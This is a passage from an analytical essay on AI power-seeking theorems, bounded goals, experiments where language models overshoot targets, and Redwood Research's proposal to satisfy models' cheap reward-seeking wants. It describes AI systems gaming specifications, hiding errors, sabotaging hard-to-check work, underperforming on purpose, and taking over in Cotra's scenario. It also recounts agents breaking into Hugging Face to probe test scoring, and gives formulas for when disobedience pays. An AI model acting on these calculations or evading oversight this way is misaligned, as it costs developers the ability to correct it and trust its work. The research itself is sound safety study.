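V(s) is the discounted total reward the agent gets from s if it acts optimally. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for the state the agent is already in, and the factor in front turns the total into an average per step. If each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, a shutdown state that the agent can never leave has a power of 1/2. If the agent can choose between two states to stay in, the power is 2/3, and if it can choose among n such states within one step, the power is n/(n + 1).

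Turner and colleagues judge whether "most" goals favour an action by taking a reward function and counting how many ways of reassigning its rewards among the states favour that action. Suppose an agent can shut down or enter a room with three places where it can stay for good, and the four final states have four different rewards. The rewards can be assigned in 24 ways. Shutdown gets the highest reward in 6 of them and a place in the room gets it in the other 18, so three quarters of the assignments favour staying on. Turner and colleagues prove that, when certain symmetries hold, at least as many assignments favour the action that keeps more options open as favour the other. For agents that maximise average reward over an endless future, the result covers many environments in which something can shut the agent down. In Pac-Man, for example, most reward functions favour staying alive, although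 few of them resemble the game's actual score.

Their general result is guaranteed to hold for only half of the assignments. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) raises this guarantee to three quarters for their toy example, and suggests that dying immediately is best for Pac-Man under perhaps only one reward function in a million.

These theorems hold even when each state's reward is limited to between 0 and 1, so they don't depend on the reward having no upper limit. They also don't show that the agent keeps accumulating capability. With rewards in that range, going from one option to two raises power by 0.17, while going from 99 to 999 raises it by less than 0.01, so even a small loss of reward could outweigh the benefit of the extra options. Turner and colleagues offer resource accumulation only as a conjecture, for agents that barely discount the future,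 and they give an environment in which seeking power is suboptimal for most reward functions.

A tolerant goal weakens the tendency further. Suppose the agent finds three of the four final states equally acceptable and the fourth unacceptable. Shutdown is acceptable in three of the four possible assignments, and in those the agent has no reason to avoid it. The share of assignments that give it a reason to stay on falls from three quarters to one quarter. Adequate-performance goals can therefore reduce the incentive to avoid shutdown, but only where being switched off can count as adequate.

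### From useful to catastrophic

The philosopher David Thorstad is a persistent critic of these results. His *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024) distinguishes three claims that people often conflate: that power helps with a wide range of goals, that a wide range of agents will pursue it, and that they will pursue it so far that they would permanently disempower humanity if they succeeded. He says that money would help him achieve many of his goals, yet he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. The argument for catastrophe depends on the third claim, but he holds that the theorems support at most the first two.

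The distinction is right, and it also shows why an upper limit on reward matters. Suppose the factory can't exceed 10 units per step without taking its neighbours' land, and the agent counts taking the land as a loss of 10,000 units. Over 60 steps, taking the land would gain it about 820 units, so it leaves the land alone. Over 100 steps it would gain more than 52,000, so it takes the land. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, calls this kind of misalignment "rapid swamping": the agent can get so much of one thing it values that this outweighs the harm of disempowering people. The delivery agent that also earned points for paperclips had the same weakness. If the factory agent could never value its total output at more than 10,000 units, taking the land would never gain it enough to outweigh the loss.

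But an agent need not abandon its scruples once the reward reaches some fixed size. Thorstad refuses to rob banks, and a larger sum in the vault presumably wouldn't change that, or at least not in proportion to the extra money. He doubts that developers would deploy a system whose values were so badly wrong. As evidence, he asked GPT-4o, an older language model, to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible. He then asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up the research, and it refused for sensible moral reasons. This shows that such a system can understand an instruction in context, but it is weak evidence of how the system would act, because what a model says it would do can differ from what it does in a long task with a strong incentive.

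His best objection to Turner and colleagues concerns how they count states. He replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that an agent can enter but never leave. If Dreamland has 97 places to stay and the room has 3, then 97% of the reward assignments favour Dreamland. This might suggest that we could easily remove the threat by offering every dangerous agent a Dreamland. More plausibly, a sophisticated agent would see the 97 places as much the same and treat them as one. But then we can infer little about what an agent will do from the number of states, and the original argument that agents would tend to avoid shutdown relied on that number.

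He adds that an agent acts on its actual values, not on rearrangements of them. Someone who wants to help an old lady across the street isn't likely to rob her just because swapping the values they place on helping and robbing would make robbery attractive. Listing more crimes the person could commit adds many rearrangements that favour crime, but doesn't make them more likely to commit one. The relevant values are those that training could easily have produced, and the theorems contain no model of training.

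Turner and colleagues partly concede this. They note that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, and suggest only that it may be hard to find one that doesn't encourage bad power-seeking. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) concedes it explicitly. He argues that a default tendency is worrying only if it is difficult to be confident before deployment that training has removed it, and he is unsure whether this is difficult.

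Dmitri Gallow, another philosopher, reaches a more limited conclusion than Bostrom from similar starting points. Thorstad reports that Gallow, assuming little about an agent's designers, finds only that the agent would tend to preserve its options, preserve its current goals, and leave less to chance. Gallow does not think a tendency to seek power follows. Disempowering humanity could even close off options, since it might leave the agent with fewer others to interact with.

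Tarsney tries to defend part of the thesis. He imagines an agent whose utility function is drawn at random, with no outcome favoured in advance, and asks whether it would more likely than not choose the more powerful position. He concludes that the claim about power contains "at least an element of truth", but that nobody can always rank an agent's options by power without knowing something about its goals. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes and two options. The first option guarantees the agent a choice between two of the outcomes. The second gives it a 50% chance to choose among all ten, and otherwise leaves it with one fixed outcome. An agent that wants exactly one of the ten, equally likely to be any of them, should take the second option, because it has a 55% chance of getting that outcome, compared with 20% under the first. An agent that would accept all but one of the ten should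 take the first option, which is certain to satisfy it, because the second has only a 95% chance of doing so.

Tarsney adds that the thesis is more predictive when an agent has a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power. This makes sense because an agent that can bring about any outcome can do at least as well as it could in any other position, whatever it wants. Thorstad's and Gallow's objections are therefore weaker for the very capable systems that the argument was originally about than for systems of ordinary ability.

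### The scale of the goal

According to Ngo, people expect AI systems to seek power because everyone has some experience of saving money and can imagine doing it better with more intelligence. He thinks this intuition may be misleading. People evolved a direct drive towards power, so it is hard to tell how much of their power-seeking comes from reasoning about how power could be useful later. Humanity conquered the world through many individuals each extending their influence a little, by making a slightly better tool or exploring slightly further, without anyone needing to plan over centuries.

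Ngo therefore restricts the argument to agents whose final goals are large enough to benefit from large-scale power, and which pursue that power even when it leads to extremes. The factory that has to make 50 units in 100 steps has no use for a rate of 5,000 units per step, and a robot that has to tidy a kitchen by six o'clock has no obvious use for large-scale power. This raises the question of where large goals would come from. He points to developers' demand for systems that can do long-term jobs, and to the possibility that goals learned on small tasks will generalise to larger ones, as human ambitions did.

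Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, point out that a trained system almost never satisfies its training objective exactly, because its data, size and training time are limited. They argue that pressure for better performance nevertheless favours behaviour that keeps the system running and makes it more capable, and they call for a limit on how far developers optimise general-purpose AI. If training doesn't reliably produce what the objective describes, an agent trained on a bounded reward may still have unbounded wants, and one trained on an unbounded reward may not keep accumulating capability. The premises about reward hold for an agent that actually pursues that reward, and developers have to test whether a particular system does.

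### Systems built to keep learning

Some researchers want systems that never run out of things to learn. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) defines a system as open-ended if its products are both novel and learnable to an observer who tries to predict them. The products are novel if, however many the observer has seen, some later product will be harder to predict than the ones before it. They are learnable if seeing more of the earlier products makes the later ones easier to predict. A machine that prints the whole numbers in order fails the first condition, because the observer soon predicts everything. A television showing static fails the second, because watching it for longer doesn't make it easier to predict. A library whose later books build on its earlier ones could meet both.

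This definition of open-endedness is based on what a system produces and does not involve reward. A system can therefore be open-ended even if each of its parts has a goal it can complete. Science is plausibly an example, since individual proofs and experiments end but the field continues.

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) built a system of this general kind in *Absolute Zero*. One language model plays two roles. As task-setter it writes small programming puzzles, such as predicting a program's output or finding an input that would produce a given output. As solver it attempts them, and a computer checks the answers by running the code. The solver earns reward for correct answers. If the solver's success rate on a task is p, the task-setter earns

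1 − p if p is between 0 and 1, and nothing if p is exactly 0 or 1.

With eight attempts per task, the task-setter receives a reward of 0.875 for a task that the solver gets right once, 0.125 for one that it gets right seven times, and nothing for one that is trivial or impossible. As the solver improves, old tasks bring less reward, so the task-setter has to find harder ones. The reward for a single task can't exceed 1, but there is no obvious limit to the total reward the task-setter can accumulate.

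The rule rewards difficulty, which isn't quite the same as progress. Suppose a puzzle has eight possible answers and the solver can only guess. About a third of the time, all eight of its attempts are wrong and the task-setter earns nothing. The task-setter still averages about 0.53 per puzzle, slightly more than it earns for a puzzle the solver gets right half the time. The solver learns nothing from guessing, so this is a version of the noisy television problem.

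Even so, training on self-set tasks raised the average score of a 7-billion-parameter model, already trained on code, by 10.2 percentage points on standard tests, with gains of 5 points in coding and 15.2 in mathematics. The average gain was 5.7 points for a 3-billion-parameter model and 13.2 for a 14-billion-parameter model. The training used no tasks written by people, though the starting models had learned from a great deal of human text.

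Sustaining such gains is harder, especially without a reliable way to check answers. In *R-Zero* (2025), Huang, Yu and colleagues also had a model set problems for itself, but treated the solver's most common answer as correct. A 4-billion-parameter model improved by about 6.5 points in mathematics. But as the problems got harder over three rounds, the share of these answers that were actually correct fell from 79% to 63%. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) reports that unguided systems of this type often plateau quickly or get worse, and that adding a small amount of human-written data helps.

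In terms of the factory, the supply of tasks may be endless, but each round of investment raises the rate by less than the one before, and a round trained on wrong answers can lower it. Checking answers by running code avoids the problem of wrong answers, which may be why self-set training has its clearest successes in programming and mathematics. The model earns reward for setting and solving problems, but the researchers decide how many rounds to run, and the model cannot buy more computers. An agent that controlled its own training budget would be in the factory's position, and would have a reason to spend that budget on growth for as long as growth increased its total reward.

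## Whether language models keep to a target once they reach it

The factory and the paperclip maker pursue their rewards exactly, but a language model may not. Developers first train it to continue text, and when someone gives it a task, the target is part of its input text. It might therefore stop once it has enough, even if it never had a bounded reward, or continue past a target even when overshooting loses it points.

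### Managing one quantity and managing two

In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2026) used four small simulations to test whether language models keep to a target once they reach it. At each step, the model read the current state and its latest rewards, replied with one or two whole numbers, and saw the result. Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini each did ten runs of 100 steps and could see the full history of the current run.

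In the simplest task, the model has to keep a bodily level near a target. The level changes at random by −5 to +3 units per step, so it falls by one unit on average. The model can raise it by eating potatoes but can't lower it. As in Keramati and Gutkin's theory, too much is as bad as too little. If the level is more than 10 units from the target in either direction, the model loses 10 points per unit of distance at every step. It gains 1 point for each unit it eats.

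That last reward has no upper limit, so the task isn't a pure case of a sufficiency-driven goal, but the reward gives the model almost no reason to overshoot. The model has to eat about one unit per step to hold any level steady, so staying 10 units above the target gains it only about 10 points over the whole run. At 11 units above the target, it loses 110 points per step.

| Task | What the model has to do | What happened |
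|---|---|---|
| One target | Keep one level near its target | Both models mostly succeeded |
| Two targets | Keep two independent levels near their targets | Both models sometimes drove one level far past its target or neglected one |
| Renewable crop | Harvest a crop that regrows more when more is left | GPT-4o mini took too little, Claude 3.5 Haiku too much |
| Two growing totals | Divide up to ten units per step between two totals, each worth less per unit as it grows | Both models tended to put everything into one total |

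In the crop task, the models sometimes harvested too little rather than too much. When the stock is at its maximum of 20 units, a model can harvest 5 at every step and the stock will always refill. In one run, GPT-4o mini had a full stock in the last steps but kept cycling through harvests of 2, 3 and 4 units, about 40% less than it could have taken.

### How the runs went past the target

In the most extreme published run, GPT-4o mini had a target for each of two quantities, A and B. It corrected shortfalls sensibly for the first few steps, but at step 8 it added 5 units to B, which was already 3 units above its target. By step 26, B was 284 units too high. At step 31 the model gave B 15 units, and from then on it increased the amount by 5 each step, with only minor interruptions. At step 99 it gave B 325 units, which earned 325 points, while the penalty for B's distance from its target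 was over 100,000. The run ended with B 10,978 units too high.

In all the published steps of that run, A stayed within 10 units of its target. Other runs went wrong more slowly. One stayed on target for about 40 steps but ended 227 units over on one level, and another ended 131 over. Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta, who did this work, report in *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes* that models that go wrong in this way usually don't recover.

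In the task with two growing totals, Claude 3.5 Haiku began one run with A at 110 and B at 120, so it was right to favour A. It divided its ten units 5–5, then 6–4, 7–3 and 8–2, which brought the totals to 149 and 151. It then moved to 9–1 and soon to 10–0, where it stayed until the end, when the totals were 1,076 and 154. The last ten units earned 0.9 points in A and would have earned 6.3 in B. The imbalance reduced the score by a further 460 points in that step alone.

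These traces show that the failure can happen, but not how often. Pihlakas and Kuriakose picked the excerpts by hand to illustrate failures, and they report no total scores. Pihlakas and colleagues argue that averages would mislead, because runs go wrong at different steps and on different targets, so the failures partly cancel out. That is a good reason not to average the curves, but it doesn't explain why they give no count of failed runs, which would avoid these problems. They do publish the raw logs, so anyone could count the failures themselves.

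Another serious limitation is that both models are small and date from 2024, and the February 2026 revision adds no others. The results are therefore weak evidence about the much more capable systems that companies now run for hours at a time.

Pihlakas and Kuriakose told the models to "optimise for the best rewards" but not to stop at a given level. The experiment therefore tests whether a model can infer from its rewards how much is enough, which is harder than following an explicit instruction to keep both levels at 100. For the two growing totals, they also tried adding a sentence saying that balance was beneficial. The models did better, but some runs still failed, including one in which GPT-4o mini gave B all ten units from the sixth step to the last.

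### Targets that cost something to reach

In practice, each attempt to reach a target often uses resources. Cao, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *SimulCost*, had language models choose settings for physics simulations, such as how finely to divide space. The result has to reach a stated accuracy, and a finer setting than necessary wastes computation. This is similar to the classifier with a 5% target, except that the model also has to limit the computation its attempts use.

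In the main version, with 2,304 tasks, the model can make up to ten attempts. After each one, it learns whether the result was accurate enough and how much computation it has used so far. It can stop whenever it judges the result satisfactory. Leading models succeeded in 66–81% of tasks, compared with 45–62% with only one attempt. But they were 1.5 to 2.7 times slower than a simple program that scans through the possible settings. Cao and colleagues therefore recommend that the model call such a program instead of relying only on its own reasoning.

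A model can use more computation than necessary by continuing after it has an adequate answer or by making one bad guess. If computation rises with the cube of the resolution, a single attempt at twice the necessary resolution uses as much as eight adequate ones. The overall slowdown is therefore weak evidence that models fail to stop once they have an adequate answer, and better evidence that they are poor at estimating how much precision a target requires.

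How a designer states a limit can also change how much a model requests. *Multi-Agent AI Safety as an Institutional Design Problem* (Abdullah X, 2026) describes an experiment of 960 runs in which four agents request shares of a common resource. Telling the agents the exact figure for a cap changed their requests, even though the cap was the same. Agents that based their requests only on need should have requested the same amount either way, unless knowing the figure affected what they could get. A designer who announces a maximum therefore can't assume that it affects only the agents that would have exceeded it.

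Letting a model choose its own target may be worse than giving it one. In a slot-machine experiment by Lee and colleagues (2025), which Pihlakas and colleagues cite, language models went bankrupt much more often when they could set their own target amounts and bet sizes. Because the experiment introduced both choices together, larger bets may explain some or all of the increase.

### Searching in too few places

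Language models often search too narrowly, though a system that never had enough might be expected to search widely for something better. In *Prior Knowledge or Search*, Redko, Ivanova and colleagues (2026) asked three models to find the lowest point of an unknown function in 50 attempts. The models saw only the permitted range and the results of their earlier attempts.

The comparison was CMA-ES, a standard search method that draws its guesses from a bell-shaped cloud, then moves and reshapes the cloud as results come in. The table gives averages over the three models:

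| Problems | Language model did better | CMA-ES did better | Area searched by language model | Area searched by CMA-ES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 invented functions | 82 | 18 | 35% | 45% |
| 100 problems from physics | 40 | 60 | 22% | 71% |
| 48 standard tests in two dimensions | 26 | 22 | 26% | 37% |
| 48 standard tests in five dimensions | 13 | 35 | 20% | 41% |

The invented functions have many low points, so a model that heads for the nearest one usually does well, but the physics problems have isolated low points that it can easily miss. The models tended to move in nearly straight lines and then refine the best point they had found. When Redko and colleagues gave them ten random starting points, the models always made a next guess close to the best of the ten, even when instructed to balance exploring against refining.

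More exploration is not always better. Redko and colleagues also placed the models inside a program that forced them to branch out, and the models searched 79–96% of the area on average but did worse than the unassisted models on all four sets of problems. They also tested a hybrid in which the model could override CMA-ES's guesses and CMA-ES learned from the results. The hybrid did better than the model alone on the physics problems and the five-dimensional tests.

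A model can search too narrowly without satisficing, which means stopping at a result that is good enough. This task set no level that counted as enough, and the models kept improving until near the end. On average they found their best point at attempt 39 to 46 out of 50, later than CMA-ES did. They lacked a reason to look elsewhere, a weakness that curiosity bonuses in training are meant to correct.

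### Why a model would run past its target

Pihlakas and Kuriakose call the failures in their simulations "runaway" behaviour and suggest that models may fall back on unbounded maximising when they are uncertain. The traces don't fit this explanation well. Resources in the two-target task were unlimited, so an agent maximising B could have requested a million units at once. GPT-4o mini instead raised its request by 5 units at a time. It also resumed the sequence after an interruption, giving B 80 units, then none while it topped up A, then 85.

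This looks more like a model continuing a pattern in its own earlier replies, which Pihlakas and Kuriakose offer as another explanation. Language models learn to continue text, and by step 40 a run contains dozens of the model's own numbers. Claude's divisions of 5–5, 6–4, 7–3 and 8–2 form a series, and the model followed it past the point of balance. On this view, the model overshot because it kept continuing a correction that was no longer right.

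Other experiments give this explanation some support. Cao and colleagues found that worked examples raised a model's success on its first attempt by 17–29%, but also kept it within the range of settings in the examples, so it did worse when it had several attempts. Pihlakas and colleagues also cite work by Schmied and colleagues (2025), who found that language models playing simple games favour actions that appear often in their history. The narrow search that Redko and colleagues observed fits this explanation less well. Their models stayed near the best of the ten starting points, not the most recent one, so they were using the results and not just copying the latest entry. Those ten points were also random samples, not the models' own choices.

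Imitation alone doesn't explain why one target was easy and two were hard. The abstract of a later version of *BioBlue* favours imitation but doesn't explain this difference. The most extreme run suggests a partial answer. In its published steps from the eighth onwards, GPT-4o mini no longer gave nothing to both levels, but always gave something to exactly one. Where the excerpt shows the level beforehand, the model gave to A if A was below its target and otherwise gave to B. With a single level, a model has nowhere else to send the resources when that level isn't short. This pattern comes from one run, and the run that ended 227 units over does not follow it consistently.

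Another possible explanation is that the models were trained on rewards that add up linearly. Suppose an agent has ten units to divide between two goals, and each unit earns 1 point for either goal. A 10–0 division then scores the same as 5–5, and if one goal earns 1.1 points per unit, putting all ten units into that goal scores highest. If the score for each goal is instead the square root of the units it receives, 5–5 scores 4.5 and 10–0 only 3.2. Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest that models trained on linear sums of rewards learn to concentrate on one goal. They point out that a 2022 paper on training an assistant combined helpfulness and harmlessness with linear weights.

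This could explain why a model ends up at 10–0, but not why it gets there one unit at a time. It explains the two-target failures even less well. A model that added up the rewards it saw would have stopped feeding B, because the penalty was hundreds of times larger than the gain. The explanation holds only if training left a habit strong enough to override those figures, and nobody outside the companies knows exactly how they trained these two models. Pihlakas's research group, Three Laws, published a plan in December 2025 for training with rewards that flatten out. Training otherwise identical models on both kinds of reward would be a fair test of the explanation.

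The models may also be bad at long tasks. They started well, so they could do the arithmetic, and GPT-4o mini kept managing A while B ran away, so it had not lost track of everything. But models can fail in many ways on long runs. In Vending-Bench, a simulated vending-machine business that Pihlakas and colleagues also cite, models forgot orders, misread delivery schedules and got stuck in loops, and these failures had no clear link to running out of memory. If a long run produces many kinds of error, researchers who look for runaway behaviour will find some. Pihlakas and Kuriakose also suggest that repetition may gradually shift a model's internal state, but they did not measure this.

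Imitation is the best explanation of how the numbers grew, though weak ability may explain why the models did not detect and correct the pattern. The current state contains everything the model needs for these tasks, so researchers could test for imitation by removing the history and showing only the latest figures. If the runaway behaviour disappeared, imitation would be the likely cause, but if it persisted, a habit from training would become more plausible. Running the same tasks on newer models would show how much of the problem was due to weak ability.

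### Limits set from outside

A designer can also enforce a sufficient level from outside the model. *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) applies Simon's idea while a model is generating its answer, without retraining it. The method maximises one main quality, such as helpfulness, while requiring others, such as harmlessness, to reach a threshold. It is only partly sufficiency-driven, because no level of the main quality counts as enough.

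In BioBlue's two-target task, a simple program outside the model could refuse any request to add to a quantity that is already above its target. In the most extreme run, this rule would have blocked the 5 units for B at step 8 and every later addition, whatever caused the model to ask for them. The designer would need only the target and a reliable reading of the level.

Such a check is harder to build for open-ended work, where no single number measures how much the agent has done. A capable agent may also investigate how its work is measured. During a test, OpenAI agents broke into the company Hugging Face. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the test's scoring worked.

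## Meeting an AI system's inexpensive wants

An AI system may investigate how its work is scored because training has left it wanting high scores. A "want" here is a tendency to act in ways that bring something about, whether or not the system feels anything. The developer can try to train the want away, watch the system closely, or give it a high score. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences*, which Alex Mallen wrote in March 2026, argues for giving it the score. The designs in earlier sections build "enough" into a goal that a designer writes, and Mallen applies the same idea to wants that training has produced by accident.

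### Which wants are inexpensive

Some evidence suggests that training makes models want high scores. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) found that all the frontier models it tested exploited flaws in their task specifications, and that reinforcement learning for reasoning substantially increased the rate. A model could do this out of habit, without wanting a score. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* comes closer to showing a want, because it found that a model relied more on hints about reward and less on direct instructions as capability training went on. OpenAI reports on its alignment blog that partly trained versions of several frontier models reason explicitly about what the grader will reward, without special prompting.

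OpenAI's definition of reward-seeking covers both a system that values the grader's approval for its own sake and one that seeks approval as a means to something else, such as avoiding modification. The difference is crucial to Mallen's proposal because a high score satisfies the first system, but satisfies the second only if it helps the system get what it wanted the approval for.

Mallen therefore separates inexpensive wants from ambitious or otherwise costly ones that can sound very similar:

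| What the system wants | What it would cost to grant |
|---|---|
| A high score on the present task | Almost nothing |
| A training update that reinforces what it just did, even if nobody uses the updated version | About 70% more computation, if done for every output |
| To be the version that does the company's most important work | A say in which systems the company uses |
| High scores as a means to lasting power | Some of people's own power |
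| To disable monitoring or hide its errors | The harm the developer is trying to prevent |

Only the first two are inexpensive. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* (Mallen, May 2026) adds that a system that wants reward only for its present task has little reason to help other copies of itself, and would report their misbehaviour if that earned it a reward.

### Finding the right payment

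The developer has to find out how much is enough for a given system. Mallen proposes using real choices with real payments:

1. Take a task like those the system will do in use.
2. Fix a neutral outcome for a system that someone catches misbehaving, such as no payment or the average reward from its recent training.
3. Decide how close to full satisfaction to bring the system, for example 99%.
4. Offer it a choice between a guaranteed payment and a 99% chance of whatever inexpensive outcome it wants most, with the neutral outcome otherwise. Adjust the payment until the system is indifferent between the two.
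5. Repeat this for other kinds of task, since the right payment for programming may differ from the right one for conversation.
6. In use, give the system that payment on every task unless someone sees it undermining the developer's control.

The guaranteed payment represents cooperation, and the gamble represents subversion. The payment could be a score, money or anything else the system turns out to want, and the developer can add a small bonus for good work. If the system prefers the gamble no matter how large the payment is, the developer can instead offer the system a chance at its favourite outcome. A cooperative system would get that outcome with probability 0.99 + 0.01 × score, where score is its task score between 0 and 1, and a system caught in subversion would get nothing.

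Offering a system different amounts of what it wants in different trials works only for wants that the developer can meet one task at a time. If a system wants its weights (the numbers that make up the trained network) stored permanently, the developer will either store them or not, so it can't honestly vary the offer between trials. It would have to ask the system about the want or present hypothetical choices instead.

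### Why a satisfied system has less to gain

Mallen compares these wants to hunger. Evolution made people care about food for reasons that have nothing to do with morality, and a hungry person can still be good. But almost anyone would lie, cheat or steal if that were the only way to eat, so stable societies try to let their members get food honestly.

A second comparison, with a hungry dog, applies to work that people can't check. Hunger makes a dog more obedient as long as it thinks obedience is the best way to get food. If the trainer can't see the dog, or someone has spilled a bag of food nearby, a hungry dog is less helpful than a fed one. Much AI safety research is similarly hard to supervise, because nobody can easily tell good work from work that only looks good.

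The size of the effect follows from the procedure. Give the system's favourite inexpensive outcome a value of 1 and the neutral outcome a value of 0, so that the payment is worth 0.99. Suppose successful disobedience brings the favourite outcome and failure brings the neutral one. If the system thinks disobedience would succeed with probability p, and that the developer will keep the promise with probability c, it gains by disobeying only if

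p > 0.99 × c.

A system that fully trusts the developer gains by disobeying only if it is more than 99% sure of success. Without payment, if it expected an average score of 0.4 from honest work, it would gain by disobeying whenever its chance of success was above 40%.

Mallen applies this to a scenario by the researcher Ajeya Cotra. In her story, developers catch an AI hiding flaws in its work and train against this, which selects for an AI that hides them better. After several rounds they see no misbehaviour, and eventually the AI takes over. If the developers had met its wants from the start, it would have had little reason to hide anything and more reason to admit what it wanted, since that was the way to get it.

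### Trying less hard

People who commented on drafts disagreed most about whether a satisfied system would do worse work. Some could not see why it would, and others thought this would almost certainly make the proposal unworkable. Mallen thinks some loss of performance is fairly likely. Perhaps a system keeps trying after its code has failed the tests ten times because it wants reward.

Suppose another attempt would raise the system's chance of passing by 20 percentage points, but its slight preference for brevity counts 0.05 against trying. Without a guaranteed reward, the attempt gains it 0.2, so it tries again. With a guaranteed reward of 0.99 and a bonus of 0.01 for passing, the attempt gains it only 0.002, so it stops. A system that wanted only a high score would continue even for 0.002, which is why Mallen says that, in theory, a guaranteed reward just short of full satisfaction doesn't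 reduce effort at all.

Mallen replies that developers can measure the loss before they deploy a satisfied system widely, and that a little extra training might remove it. Mallen also suggests that the loss would mostly occur where satisfying the system was unnecessary, because a system that doesn't ruthlessly pursue the last bit of reward is unlikely to take over the world for reward. This last reply is weak because the system in the example, which gives up 0.002 to save effort, could still have a strong reason to disobey to gain 0.6 if developers didn't satisfy it.

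Satisfying an AI system's wants might even improve its work. If a system is mostly helpful and cheats only because it wants a score, a guaranteed score leaves it motivated mainly by helpfulness. In that case Mallen would also drop the bonus, so that the quality of the work no longer depends on how well people can check it.

### Whether training would bring the want back

Training a satisfied system to work harder may undo the satisfaction. Mallen calls this "hedonic adaptation", after the way people get used to good fortune. A system that receives 99% of what it wants for obeying would lose 99 times as much if caught disobeying as it would gain if it succeeded. If training makes the last 1% matter ten times as much, the loss is only about ten times the possible gain, and the system would disobey if it had a 91% chance of success.

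Mallen's answer is to run the choices again during or after training and adjust what the system receives. This helps if training has only changed which inexpensive things the system wants, but not if nothing inexpensive satisfies it any more. Mallen concedes that making a system safe in this way may fundamentally conflict with making it try hard.

### Whether the system would believe the promise

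Under the same formula, if the system gives the promise only a 60% chance of being kept, it gains by disobeying at anything above about 59%. It has reason to distrust the promise because developers control its training and could have planted any of its beliefs, including a memory of past payments. It might also expect them to stop paying once they no longer need its trust.

Mallen expects training to remove extreme distrust because such distrust makes systems less productive. To reduce the distrust that remains, developers should deliver what they promise, even in experiments, and set up institutions that make those promises hard to break.

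A want that is inexpensive for the developer to meet is also inexpensive for others, so a rival, a criminal or another AI could promise the system the same reward for help against the developer. Redwood Research lists this kind of manipulation among the main dangers of systems that seek reward. If the developer already satisfies the system, others have less to offer, but only while the system expects the developer to stay in control.

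### When ambition is what remains

Suppose 90% of a system's motivation is an inexpensive want and 10% is a desire for long-term power. Once the inexpensive want is met, the desire for power alone guides most of the system's choices. Mallen accepts that this could be a decisive reason not to meet the inexpensive want, and says that developers should first be fairly confident that the system has no ambitious wants.

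Even then the payment does some good, because the system still has a lot to lose. If sabotage would be worth 0.1 to its ambition and getting caught would cost it a payment worth 0.89, sabotage is attractive only when the chance of detection is below about 10%. Unfortunately, that may describe a good deal of safety research. Mallen's overall judgements depend on what else drives the system:

| What drives the system | Safety | Work that is hard to check | Mallen's verdict |
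|---|---|---|---|
| Only a want for reward, with bonuses | Notably better | The same in theory | Probably good |
| 90% a want for reward, 10% a desire for power, no bonuses | Much worse | Perhaps more deliberate underperformance, less visible cheating | Probably bad |
| 90% a want for reward, 10% helpfulness and honesty, no bonuses | Notably better | Unclear; perhaps less effort, but much less cheating | Very good if the work improves |

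A reader of the post objected that overseers who hope to prevent revolt by treating people well have a bad record. Mallen similarly argues that well-fed people who oppose a government have more time and energy to organise against it. The comparison with revolts is fair for a system that resents being controlled, but less so for one that wants only a score, if such systems exist.

An inexpensive want may also turn into an ambitious one. *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* describes how a single copy of a system, perhaps given an unusually large task, could adopt a long-term goal and pass it to other copies through shared notes or memory. A developer relying on tests done before deployment would then be meeting wants the system no longer had.

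### Systems far more powerful than people

No reward restrains a system that is certain it would succeed in overpowering its developers. Mallen concedes this and presents the method as a way through an early period, when systems can do valuable safety work but can't yet overpower their developers. Later, taking even a trivial reward by force may be more reliable than trusting people to keep providing it. Satisfying a system reduces what it would gain by taking over but doesn't rule out any action, just as a satisficer is still free to build a maximiser.

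A weaker system could also rebel because it overestimates its chances. The formula uses the system's own estimate of p, and the choices in the procedure reveal little about how accurate that estimate is, because the system is told the odds in those choices but has to judge its own ability when planning to disobey.

Mallen would most prefer to avoid unintended wants altogether, slowing development if necessary. Satisfying them would also hinder research, since developers would see fewer natural examples of misbehaviour to study and to warn others with. Developers might also dismiss a dangerous action as a harmless quirk.

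### What Claude Opus 4.6 chose

Mallen tried a simplified version of the procedure on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. In two separate chats, Mallen pasted in a draft of the proposal, asked a question about the Stamp Act of 1765, and offered a choice. The model could have $50 donated to a charity it named, plus $5 for a good answer, or a 90% chance of whatever inexpensive thing it wanted most.

Mallen acknowledges that the first chat was flawed because the limit on the second option was also $50, so the guaranteed option could not be worse. The model chose the donation but said it was not confident that it had stable preferences. In the second chat, Mallen raised the limit to $60. The model refused to choose, saying that any charity it named would only be a guess at what a helpful AI would say. It answered the history question both times.

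These two answers show almost nothing about whether the model has inexpensive wants. Mallen never varied the payment to find where the model became indifferent. Even in the corrected version, a model that cared only about the amount donated would expect $54 from the gamble and up to $55 from the guaranteed option. The history question was easy, so the model had no reason to cheat on it. The model had also just read a document about finding unintended wants in AI systems, and it may have learned that admitting to such wants looks bad. Mallen notes that, in its summarised reasoning, the model denied secretly being a reward-seeker.

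In the transcript, the model names the Against Malaria Foundation, but Mallen reports giving the money to GiveDirectly. This may be an error in the write-up, but a developer who wants an AI to trust such offers has to get the recipient right.

### Training in a want that developers can meet

Seven weeks later, Redwood Research's *Fail safe(r) at alignment by channeling reward-hacking into a "spillway" motivation* identified a problem with the original plan, which is that systems may cheat by reflex rather than to get something they want. Guaranteeing a score won't stop a model that always ends a program early to pass its tests, or one that runs past a target because it is continuing its own pattern.

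The proposed remedy is to teach the system to want a high score before reinforcement learning starts, so that any cheating it learns later attaches to that want. The want would act like a spillway, the channel that carries excess water safely past a dam. No score above 1 would count as better, and the system would believe what the developer told it about its score. In use, the developer would tell it that its score is already 1, which would satisfy the want. The risks include making cheating seem acceptable, and tying the system's skills so closely to scores that it uses those skills less once it is satisfied.

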